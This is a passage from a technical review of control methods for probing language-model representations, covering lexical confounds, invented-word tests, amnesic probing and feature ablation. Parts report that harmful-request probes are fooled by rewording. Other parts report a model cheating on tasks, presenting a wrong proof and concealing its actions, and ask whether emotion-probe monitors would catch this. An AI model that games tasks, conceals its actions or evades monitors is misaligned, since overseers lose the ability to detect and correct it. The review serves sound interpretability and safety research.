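Ait Hou and Hwa also classified individual neurons. They divided the difference in a neuron's average activity between the two senses by the pooled standard deviation, and called the neuron sense-blind if the result was below 0.5 and sense-selective if it was above 2. Fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective in any layer of the four smaller models.

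The same threshold gave the figure of 18% to 36% for SAE features that respond similarly to both senses. A GPT-2 dictionary of 128,000 features had about the same proportion as one of 32,000, so more features did not separate the senses better. However, a sense-blind feature does not necessarily respond to word form. One feature responded similarly to both senses of 232 words, but it was active on 47.5% of all inputs, far too many to identify a word. Ait Hou and Hwa tested neurons more directly. Without using sense labels, they looked for neurons that respond steadily to one word and much less to others, and found that 67.3% of these were sense-blind. Until someone runs the same test on features, 18% to 36% is better treated as a rough upper limit on the share that respond to word form.

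The probe was 91.1% accurate with sense-selective neurons, 68.9% with random neurons and 41.9% with sense-blind ones. The last score is below the 50% expected from guessing, which is a warning sign because it can arise when researchers choose neurons using every sentence, including the one they then hold out for testing. If a neuron's averages for the two senses are equal over all the sentences, removing one sentence shifts the average for that sentence's sense slightly away from the sentence's own value, and the probe leans towards the wrong answer. Choosing neurons this way would also inflate the 91.1%. On the Wikipedia nouns the gap was much smaller, with 89.8% for selective neurons and 83.6% for sense-blind ones, so the sense-blind neurons together probably carry a good deal of information about sense.

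To test whether the model uses these neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activity of 142 at a time with its average value. The table gives the change in perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well, for 53 words in GPT-2:

| Neurons replaced | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
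| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

They report that replacing selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific to one sense as replacing sense-blind ones. That figure is an average over two senses. The effect for sense B is clear, but the rise of 0.55 for sense A is smaller than the fall of 0.64 from replacing random neurons.

They also tried to remove word form directly. For 62 words, they subtracted the average activity for a synonym from the average activity for the word, then found the main directions of these differences. Removing 20 of GPT-2's 3,072 dimensions cut the gap between word-only and meaning-only pairs from 0.119 to 0.047, and removing 50 reversed it. They report that this made synonyms less alike, but that would have widened the gap. Their figures are consistent only if synonyms became more alike, as expected after removing the directions in which words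 differ from their synonyms.

### Test words that never occur in training

A simpler design keeps the original texts but splits them by vocabulary, so that no word in the test set appears in the probe's training data. The probe then can't label the test set by memorising which words go with which label.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, used this split to study letter counting. Language models often fail at questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple", and the models in the study scored close to the 33% expected from guessing among one, two and three. For each letter, the researchers collected about 1,000 words per possible count and trained a linear probe to predict the count. In one test they gave the probe single tokens and kept each token on only one side of the split. In two others they kept each word on only one side, and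 gave the probe the representation at the end of the word in one test and at the end of the prompt in the other.

For Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy was above 90% for single tokens in the early layers, above 80% at the end of the word, and below 80% at the end of the prompt. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models represent the count but fail to use it.

They argue that this split makes a control task unnecessary. The argument is sound as far as memorising goes. A probe can't predict a control task's random label for a word it wasn't trained on, so every probe would score at chance on the control task, and selectivity would equal the probe's accuracy on the real task minus chance.

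Even with a vocabulary split, words can reveal a label in other ways. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe that detected only length would beat guessing. "Distribution" and "distributions" count as different words but contain the same number of every letter except "s". New words can also contain familiar tokens, so a probe could learn from other words how many times "i" occurs in a common ending and recognise that ending in a word it has never seen. The single-token test prevents this, and its higher accuracy suggests that familiar tokens are not the main explanation. Even in that test, two tokens may differ only by a capital letter or a leading space, as in the WordNet study by He and colleagues.

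The split is an even weaker control when the annotation concerns meaning. A threat probe trained on "knife" can still detect "dagger" from its similar vector, without using the rest of the sentence. Training a second probe on the input embeddings alone, with the same split, would show how much of the score comes from this similarity.

### Invented words in real sentences

Replacing familiar words with invented ones removes most of this resemblance. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) named this method Jabberwocky probing, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They wanted to know whether probes for grammatical structure detect grammar or rely on meaning. In "The doctor reads the chart", for instance, a probe could link "reads" to "chart" because people read charts.

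They started from a database of one-syllable invented words and kept those that looked plausible as English. After adding regular endings, they had 1,361 word forms. They then replaced each word in the test part of an English corpus if they had an invented word of the same grammatical form. "The doctor reads the chart" might become "The glorp traves the slink". Words such as "the" stayed in place, and the annotated sentence structure stayed the same.

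The probes were trained on ordinary sentences. One of them predicts which words are directly linked, and its score is the percentage of links it gets right. On the invented words, this score fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. All three models still beat the baselines, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than a probe given only fastText vectors and each word's position.

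Another probe predicts how many links separate each pair of words and is scored by the rank correlation between its predictions and the true numbers. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared the models with a baseline that ignores the words and always predicts a typical structure for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next. Such simple rules do well partly because the task is easy. It ignores the direction and type of links, so a five-word sentence has only 125 possible structures, compared with over a billion when both are included.

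The models may still represent grammar despite the lower scores, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not claim otherwise. A probe trained on ordinary sentences may rely on clues from meaning even if purely grammatical information is also present. They would have preferred to train the probes on invented words too, but did not have enough of them. Invented words also remove some grammatical information along with meaning. A reader knows that "devour" takes an object and "sleep" does not, but cannot know whether "trave" takes one. The model may also split an unfamiliar word into an unusual sequence of tokens, which could make the word's representation harder to decode for reasons unrelated to grammar or meaning.

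*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) replaces words with other real words. To address the problem of objects, it requires a replacement to have appeared elsewhere in the corpus as the same part of speech, with the same relation to the word it depends on and the same kinds of words depending on it. A verb with an object can therefore only be replaced by another verb that has had one. The researchers also added rules for each of five languages, such as changing "an" to "a" in English. Human judges accepted 78% of the English sentences as grammatical, compared with 36% from an earlier method that matched words without using sentence structure, although they judged only 39 sentences of each kind.

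Probes did worse on these sentences than on the originals but kept most of their accuracy. They lost more accuracy in predicting which words are linked than in naming the type of link. Parts of speech may explain this difference, because they are good clues to the type of link and stay the same when the words change. The test of Arps and colleagues uses real words, and a probe can learn a real word's usual part of speech from the word alone, so the test is a weaker control for word identity than Jabberwocky probing.

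### Harmless requests in the wording of harmful ones

Some developers use probes to detect harmful requests to an AI system. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether such probes respond to harm or to wording. They trained probes on the representation of each request's last token, using collections of harmful requests and ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections. A simple classifier that counted words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, so the probes usually had little room to do better.

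They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words and keep the structure, so that a request for instructions to make a bomb became one about making bread. In a further step, GPT-4o rephrased these harmless requests without changing what they asked for. The table gives the percentage of requests that the probes classified correctly, with instructions from the Alpaca collection as the harmless training examples:

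| Model and harmful collection | Original | Harmful words replaced | Replaced and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

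Across all the collections in this experiment, the probes accepted only 8% to 37% of the requests with replaced words and flagged the rest as harmful. Most of these requests asked for nothing dangerous, so the probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of harmful requests. Single words also affected the probes, which wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

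The replacements may have left traces of the originals. GPT-4o was told to choose harmless words that sound or look like the harmful ones, such as "book" for "bomb". Words with similar spellings may share tokens, and the resulting requests can be odd enough to look suspicious on their own. Some requests may also have remained partly harmful. These problems could explain some of the false alarms, but probably not rates of 63% to 92%.

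The recovery after rephrasing is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the removal of the telltale phrasing. But GPT-4o also gave the requests its own style, and an earlier OpenAI model had written the Alpaca instructions, so the rephrased requests may have come to resemble the harmless training examples. The design also lacks one of the four combinations in a two-by-two comparison, harmful requests in new phrasing. If the probes classified those as harmless too, they would be classifying anything unfamiliar as harmless. Another experiment in the paper suggests that they might, because probes trained on one harmful collection recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two others.

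Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether requests were harmful, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to extract this understanding. But they asked only about the original requests, which word counts also classify very well. Asking about the rewritten requests would be a fairer test.

These results apply to probes whose training data let them succeed by wording alone. A new probe trained with rewritten requests among its harmless examples could not rely on the phrasing, so its score would be better evidence of what the representations contain. Training on statements with opposite wording kept the truth probes of Marks and Tegmark from relying on phrasing.

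### Cue words in ordinary text

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, apply a similar approach to SAE features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. They count a feature as a reasoning feature only if it stays inactive on ordinary text that contains phrases typical of reasoning and stays active on reworded reasoning.

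For each of the 100 candidate features in each model and layer, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly in reasoning texts. They inserted these tokens into 64-token passages of ordinary text in several ways, such as placing three at the start or scattering them through the passage. They then divided the rise in the feature's average activation by the pooled standard deviation and kept the largest result across the insertion methods. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded, depending on the model, layer and reasoning texts.

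That range includes weak responses, with rises as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 main comparisons, between 23 and 66 of the 100 candidates reached 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect. Even a large effect can be a small absolute change if the feature is almost always inactive in ordinary text, because the standard deviation is then small. Keeping the strongest result also gives each feature several chances to pass the lowest threshold by luck.

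A recipe with "Wait" and "Let" scattered through it is no longer ordinary prose, and a feature might respond to the disruption rather than to the inserted words. Inserting unrelated words in the same places would provide a comparison. A feature that marks places where the writer is about to reconsider would also respond to the insertions, because it would often be most active on "Wait". The experiment shows that the word is enough to activate the feature, which disqualifies it under the strict definition, but it does not show that the feature detects nothing else.

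For features that did not respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. Gemini generated a hypothesis about what each feature detects and wrote texts that fitted it but contained no reasoning, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opens with "Okay". A text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the best reasoning example. Gemini also reworded the reasoning texts that activated the feature most, and a reworded text counted if its activation stayed below a twentieth of the best example's. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop after three successes of each kind. None of the 248 features qualified as a reasoning feature, and Gemini labeled 236 of them, with high confidence, as responding to something else.

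The result of zero out of 248 may reflect the search as much as the features. Three counterexamples show that a feature can fail, but not how often it fails on natural text. The rewording may also have removed some of the reasoning, because an argument rewritten as a polished explanation can keep its content but lose the steps that led to its conclusion. Running the same search on a feature whose meaning nobody disputes, such as one for French text, would show whether any feature can pass. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by differences in activation, so a model could still represent reasoning across many features.

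### Reasoning types from different datasets

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, studied a case in which each label had its own question format. They took 250 questions from each of three datasets and assigned each dataset a reasoning type. They labelled the logic puzzles of LogiQA as deductive, the science questions of ARC-Challenge as inductive, and the αNLI questions, which ask for the best explanation of two observations, as abductive. A linear probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy.

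Sahoo and colleagues left the questions unchanged and used regression to predict each representation from the dataset it came from, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They then subtracted the prediction. A probe on what remained scored about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the original separation came entirely from format.

The regression could hardly have produced any other result. Predicting a representation from its dataset amounts to predicting the dataset's average, so subtracting the prediction leaves approximately

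r = h − (average h for that dataset)

All three datasets then have an average of zero, so a linear probe, which separates groups mainly by their averages, can barely distinguish them. Since each dataset supplies only one label, this would happen even if the model represented the three types of reasoning perfectly. The paper acknowledges that including the dataset in the regression may remove genuine information, and leaves a regression on only the number of options and the response length to future work. The same problem would arise in the threat example if every threat and no harmless sentence contained a weapon word, because no statistical correction could then separate the two explanations.

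Their other checks do not resolve this either. A probe for the dataset also scores 100%, but its labels are the original ones renamed. The αNLI questions have two answer options and the others have four, so a classifier given only the number of options should identify all the αNLI questions and half of the rest, for a score of 67%. The paper reports 33.3%, which suggests an error in that check. When the researchers kept only the questions with four options, a probe still separated the logic puzzles from the science questions almost perfectly. The number of options therefore cannot explain the result, but those two datasets also differ in topic, vocabulary and type of reasoning.

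They also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three types, and the closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. They take this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. But with 750 questions, 42.5% is about five standard errors above guessing, so the written reasoning seems to differ a little between datasets. The difference could come from the reasoning itself or from the subject matter.

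A better test would use the same statements for all three types, such as "every key on this ring opens the shed", "this key is from the ring" and "this key opens the shed". Deduction infers the third statement from the first two. Induction infers the first statement from several keys that are from the ring and open the shed. Abduction infers from the first and third statements that the key probably came from the ring. The vocabulary and topic hardly change, so a probe that still identified the type could not be relying on them. It might still rely on the order of the statements, so the researcher would have to vary that too.

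## What the controls cannot settle

A real match can disappear under one of these controls, and even all of them together cannot rule out that a match comes from something nobody thought to control for.

### When the words are part of the concept

In the earlier example of nouns labelled as animals or not, a baseline that is given the words leaves almost no room for improvement. Conditional probing will then give every language model a score close to zero, however well the model represents animals. Subtracting the baseline has removed the knowledge being tested along with the words, a mistake known as over-control.

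Whether a word is a confound depends on why it occurs with the label. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (Yu, Zoh and colleagues, 2024) defines a *mediator* as a variable on the causal path from a cause to its outcome. In the threat example, someone may write "knife" to frighten a neighbour, and the annotator may call the message a threat because of that word. The word is then a mediator between the writer's intent and the annotator's label, and holding it constant leaves only the threats that the writer conveyed in some other way. If the researchers instead took their threats from police files on stabbings and their harmless sentences from a gardening website, "knife" would mark the source of a sentence, and controlling for it would be right.

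Both histories could produce the same table of 400, 100, 100 and 400 sentences, so no analysis of those counts can distinguish them, but new annotations can. The researcher replaces each weapon word with a harmless one, leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged and asks new annotators to label the result. "I'll be outside your house with a knife" is no longer a clear threat when "knife" is replaced with "cake", so the word is part of the threat in that sentence. "You'll pay for this, and I'm keeping your knife" is just as threatening with "umbrella", which shows that the threat there doesn't depend on the weapon word.

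If the labels often change with the word, a low score after subtraction is evidence only against the claim that the model adds something from context. Hewitt and colleagues designed conditional probing to test that narrower claim. Researchers could use this reasoning to excuse any failed control by declaring afterwards that the words were part of the concept. To guard against this, they can run the replacement test before the probe and report the score both with and without the words.

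### Imperfect measures of the words

A baseline removes only the lexical properties that someone measured, and only as far as the measurement is accurate. For example, a list of weapon words may include "knife" and "gun" but leave out "blade" and "petrol".

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, which are related only because both rise in hot weather. Over 120 days the two correlated at 0.49. Holding the recorded temperature constant reduced the correlation to −0.02, but holding constant people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. Epidemiologists call this leftover association residual confounding. The ratings had a *reliability* of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variance reflected the actual temperature. In 10,000 repetitions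 using the ratings, 92% gave a spurious significant correlation.

The same thing can happen with texts. Suppose a feature's activation m and the annotators' threat ratings h are related only through how menacing the vocabulary is, w. If m correlates with w at 0.6 and h correlates with w at 0.5, then m and h correlate at 0.30, and holding w constant would bring this to zero. With a measure of w that has reliability α and purely random errors, the partial correlation is

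(1 − α) · r(m, w) · r(h, w) / √[(1 − α · r(m, w)²)(1 − α · r(h, w)²)]

For α = 0.7 this is 0.11. In a sample of 100 texts, 0.11 is about one standard error, too small to report. In a sample of 1,000 it is more than three and a half standard errors, so collecting more data makes the spurious result look more certain.

Westfall and Yarkoni calculate how often a test with a nominal 5% error rate gives a false positive when the confound explains everything. With 120 observations and correlations of 0.5 with the confound, the rate is 9% if the measures' reliability is 0.8 and 20% if it is 0.4. Probing studies often use tens of thousands of tokens. With 30,000 observations, the rates are 25% and 76%, even when the correlations are only 0.2.

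Sorting a measure into bands adds further error. According to Yu and colleagues, broad bands leave residual confounding unless the true relationship rises in steps only where the bands meet. This confounding can affect both shuffling labels within bands of word frequency and matching words by frequency bin. Yu and colleagues also warn that errors are often not random. If the researcher compiled the weapon list after reading the threats, the list will be more complete for threats than for harmless sentences, and the bias could go in either direction.

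A researcher who can't measure the words perfectly can still work out how poor the measure would have to be for the words to explain everything. If the errors are random and w′ is the measured version of w, this happens at a reliability of

α* = r(m, w′) · r(h, w′) / r(m, h)

In the earlier pairwise example, where the partial correlation was 0.14, α* is 0.60 × 0.50/0.40, or 0.75. That partial correlation should not persuade a reader who doubts that a count of shared words captures three quarters of the variance in lexical similarity. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include the reliability in the analysis and can show under what assumptions an association remains.

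### How strong the baseline should be

Using a stronger text baseline creates another problem, because a strong enough text model registers more than words. A sentence-embedding model may represent "I know where your daughter goes to school" as menacing. If it predicts the labels as well as the probe does, both may have captured the threat, and subtracting one score from the other would hide that. Once the baseline is strong enough to reach the ceiling, no representation can beat it.

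A series of increasingly rich baselines, as Garg recommends, shows how much depends on the choice. For the Othello model, two simpler baselines precede the summary of all placements. The first knows only which square is in question and how many moves the players have made, and the second adds information about the last four moves. The last two columns give the share of the headroom that the linear probes for disc colour and for ownership ("mine" or "yours") recover:

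| Baseline | Floor | Colour probe | Ownership probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| With recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| With all placements | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.92 |

The colour probe has an accuracy of 0.74 in every row. That is higher than a baseline based on how far the game has progressed, but lower than one based on where the discs were placed. For ownership, the richest baseline is 0.81. The ownership probe's share hardly changes between baselines, so its interpretation does not depend on which one is used.

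For threats, the series might run from the listed weapon words to all word counts, then to non-contextual embeddings and finally to a sentence-embedding model. Readers could stop at the last step they regard as purely lexical, but they would have to decide for themselves which step that is.

### Different controls, different answers

The researcher's threat probe has by now given five different gains:

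| Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.36 |
| The weapon-word rule | 0.06 |
| The rule with and without the representation | up to 0.09 |
| Test labels shuffled within groups, predictions kept | 0.13 |
| Guessing, on the matched 400 sentences | 0.21 |

All five are right. The 0.06 and the 0.21 look hardest to reconcile, since both are meant to remove the effect of weapon words. On the matched sentences the weapon-word rule does no better than guessing, so the two figures measure the same thing, the probe's lead over the rule, on different mixtures of sentences. Let s be the share of sentences in which the weapon word agrees with the label. The probe is right on 96.25% of those and 45% of the others, so its lead over the rule is

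0.9625s + 0.45(1 − s) − s = 0.45 − 0.4875s

That gives 0.06 for the original data, where s is 0.8, and 0.21 for the matched data, where s is 0.5. In a collection where weapon words agreed with the label 92% of the time, the same probe would have no lead. The 0.06 is the relevant figure for deciding whether to replace a keyword filter on messages like these, and the 0.21 is the relevant figure for judging whether the probe relies on anything besides weapon words.

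Controls disagree in the same way in published results. In the part-of-speech study by Bondielli and colleagues, the probe on SAE features passed the comparison with random tags but failed the one with input embeddings.

Beating a null also doesn't favour any particular explanation of the remaining effect. Besides weapon words, the threat probe might detect the writer's intention. It might equally detect the word "you", because threats usually address someone and sentences about museum cases don't. A researcher who suspects this can also balance second-person pronouns, and then any other difference they think of. More controls help only if they test explanations that the earlier ones didn't rule out, so adding more lists of weapons wouldn't show whether the probe detects pronouns.

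### What the annotators bring

All these controls take the labels as given, but annotators react to words too. Suppose 40 of the 400 labeled threats with a weapon word are not threats, and hurried annotators marked them because of the word. A representation that tracked real threats perfectly would score 0.96, while a probe that had also picked up the annotators' habit could score 1.00.

One check is to have several people label each sentence. If they disagree mainly about sentences with weapon words, the words are probably influencing the labels. Careful annotators may also disagree because a message is ambiguous. If six out of ten people read "See you tomorrow" as a threat, a majority vote labels it a threat, and a representation that places it halfway between threat and greeting counts as wrong. Predicting the share of annotators who chose each label would avoid this problem.

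Whoever designs the annotation also decides which categories exist. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, raises this problem about Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The report used probes for emotions, among other tools, to study episodes in which the model misbehaved. Earlier research had derived the method from 171 emotion concepts, using stories in which characters feel each emotion. The reading for emotion i is the product eᵢ · h of its direction and the representation. If s is a vector at right angles to all 171 directions, then

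eᵢ · (h + s) = eᵢ · h

for every i. The representation can therefore change along s without changing any reading.

Peiris sets out two explanations for the published results. Either the model has something that functions like emotions and drives its behaviour, or it represents situations, such as running out of options or being monitored. The emotion probes would also detect such situations, because people describe them in emotional language. Under both explanations, the "desperation" probe would be active in desperate circumstances, and pushing the representation along the probe's direction would change the model's behaviour.

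Several findings seem to fit the second explanation better. The desperation reading rose while the model was failing at a task and fell as soon as the model found a way out, even a dishonest one. In the earlier research, strengthening desperation made a model cheat more often without any sign of desperation in its text. Weakening calm also made it cheat more often, but its text was visibly agitated. The "paranoia" and "perfectionist" directions both made the newer model more cautious, although the first is an emotion and the second is a character trait.

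The evidence is suggestive at best. Anyone who has seen a reading can easily describe a situation that fits it, so the situational explanation is as hard to refute as the emotional one. Peiris also finds it anomalous that satisfaction rose while the model presented an incorrect proof, but people are often satisfied with wrong answers.

Peiris's proposed test is more useful. In two episodes the model concealed what it was doing. Anthropic's report describes SAE features for concealment that were active at the time, but it gives no emotion readings. If the emotion probes were flat in those episodes, a monitor built on them would miss concealment. That would not show that the readings in other episodes are only proxies for the situation, because concealment might involve no emotion.

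In one existing measurement of how far an SAE feature overlaps with the emotion directions, a feature for unsafe code has a cosine of about 0.13 with each of the ten closest directions. Each of these therefore accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length (0.13² = 0.017), although all 171 directions together could account for much more.

SAEs partly address the problem of categories because they find features without using labels. But people or language models then have to name the features, and may again choose from the categories they already have.

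### Removing a property from the representation

None of these comparisons shows whether the model uses what a probe can read. *Amnesic probing* tests this by removing the property and seeing whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT's last layer. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech, then removed the directions it relied on. For a single direction w of length 1, this means replacing h with

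h′ = h − (w · h)w

so that w · h′ is zero. A new classifier may find other directions, so they repeated the procedure until no linear classifier did more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered vectors to BERT's output step and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

Any damage to a vector may hurt predictions, so Elazar and colleagues used two controls. In the first, they removed the same number of random directions. In the second, they gave the correct labels back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage. They call the second control selectivity, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.

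In the main experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy was 94% before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
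| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

A probe can find where phrases start and end far more often than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time, but removing that information did no harm. BERT may have used it in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words and removed phrase-boundary information from one layer at a time, removing it from the middle layers had the largest effect.

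Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing each one. Six properties are far too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses a property.

The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions and the procedure removed 738 directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties and found that random removal did more damage than the real removal for two of them. They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, running from the average of all other words to the average of the words with that label. LEACE also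 removes one direction per label, with a proof that no linear information about the property remains. Each cell gives word accuracy after removing the property, then after removing as many random directions:

| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech (45 tags) | Part of speech (12 tags) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated removal | 8.7, 4.7 | 14.6, 4.9 | 73.0, 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5, 94.0 | 65.4, 93.9 | 86.9, 94.1 |
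| LEACE | 86.8, 93.7 | 71.0, 94.0 | 90.2, 94.0 |

Both gentler methods pass the random-direction control every time. Removing grammatical relations caused 87 points of damage in the original study, 15 with one of the gentler methods and 7 with the other. The experiments support the claim that these directions affect BERT's performance, but they don't give a stable estimate of how much.

Random directions are also a lenient control when there are few of them. Twelve random directions out of 768 account for 1.6% of the variance in the vectors on average, and the twelve directions between label averages probably account for much more. Random directions that remove as much variance as the label directions would be a fairer comparison.

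### Part of speech or the words themselves

Elazar and colleagues decided against using Hewitt and Liang's control task. A classifier can solve that task only by recognising words, so removing the directions it uses makes words harder to tell apart. BERT has to tell words apart to predict them, so its predictions would suffer whether or not it used parts of speech. When they ran the control anyway, the damage to predictions was between the damage from removing random directions and the damage from removing the directions for the real property.

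Their reasoning is sound, but it also applies to removing the part of speech. With the words masked, removing it lowered accuracy on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. English has few determiners, so directions that mark a word as a determiner also reveal much about which word it is. The drop in accuracy could come from losing the category or from losing the individual words in it. Restoring the labels does not settle this either, because the label "determiner" narrows the choice to a handful of words. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the directions they remove may correlate with the property without representing it.

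### Ablating features for single words

Features that respond to one word are a useful test because nobody disputes what they detect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, selected SAE features whose directions pointed towards the embedding of one token. Wherever such a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the representation and measured the change in the token's logit, the score from which the model calculates the token's probability. As controls, they subtracted random features of similar strength. Removing the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE.

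A statistically significant effect can be very small. In Gemma 2 2B the median change was −0.002 with one family of SAEs, compared with −0.37 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The selection method might also have produced the effect by itself. Subtracting any vector that points towards a token's embedding could lower that token's logit, whatever normally activates the feature. Cho and colleagues therefore looked for controls whose cosine with the embedding was within 0.02 of the original feature's. There were hardly any. A typical feature in Gemma had between none and two, and a typical feature in Llama had none, so they used the five closest available. These controls differed from the original features by a median of 0.18 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama. The table gives the average change in the logit:

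| Model and layer | Single-token features | Closest controls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 1 | −0.009 | −0.003 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | −0.012 | +0.005 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | −0.140 | +0.007 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | −0.475 | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 1 | −1.908 | −1.318 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | −0.510 | −0.221 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | −0.974 | −0.337 |
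| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 | −0.404 | −0.217 |

The difference is significant everywhere except in Gemma's layer 6. Cho and colleagues conclude that geometry contributes to the effect but does not account for it. This conclusion is well supported for Gemma, where the 315 controls that matched within 0.02 had almost no effect, and closer alignment was not associated with more damage among all the controls. It is weaker for Llama, because controls that were much less aligned still produced 35% to 69% of the effect. Better-matched controls might have produced more, but that dictionary contains none.

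The size of the effect also depends on the SAE. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, removing the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the logit by 0.38 with one SAE and by 2.72 with another. Because each SAE defines the feature in its own way, the size of the drop isn't a fixed property of how the model handles the word.

These features are lexical by construction, and the models use them, so showing that a model uses a feature cannot replace a test for shared words. Ablation is informative about meaning when the word stays the same and its sense varies, as in Ait Hou and Hwa's experiment on sense-selective neurons.

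### Four kinds of error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which a claim about a model can go wrong. The table applies them to the threat probe:

| Error | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The best of 80 layers scored well by luck | Permutation tests, corrections for multiple tests, repeated runs |
| Misspecification | A linear probe looks for a distinction that the model encodes nonlinearly | Several kinds of probe, compared with a ceiling |
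| Non-identifiability | "Detects threats" and "detects alarming sentences with 'you' in them" fit the data equally well | New texts or interventions on which the two explanations disagree |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | A score of 0.86 serves as evidence that the model recognises threats from context | Words-alone baselines, control tasks, untrained models, matching |

According to the paper, ordinary statistics deals with estimation error, and nulls such as randomised networks deal with much of the mismatch between measure and claim. The deeper problem, according to the paper, is non-identifiability, where two explanations fit the same data. Neither method resolves it, and more sentences of the same kind do not help, because both explanations will fit those too. The role-played conversations used to train user-attribute probes have this problem.

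For probes and SAEs, the usual cause is that many different predictors fit the same data. The paper suggests allowing fewer kinds of explanation, but here the researcher may then rule out the true one by assumption. For interventions, the difficulty is that a network may have several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour.

The paper's minimal example has an input X that is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B that both copy it, and an output that is 1 if either part is 1. Switching off either part changes nothing, because the other still produces the right output. A researcher who tests whether one part is enough will therefore find that either one is. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. To show that both parts contribute, the researcher has to set each one to 1 separately while X is 0. The output becomes 1 each time, which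 would be impossible if only the other part mattered.

A chatbot could have the same structure, where A responds to weapon words, B responds to menace, and the chatbot refuses whenever either is active. If every test message contains both weapon words and menace, or neither, removing B has no effect because A still triggers the refusals, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model ignores menace. The same problem could explain why removing phrase boundaries from BERT did no harm. Damage after a removal is evidence that the model used something in what was removed, but a lack of damage is much weaker evidence that it did not.

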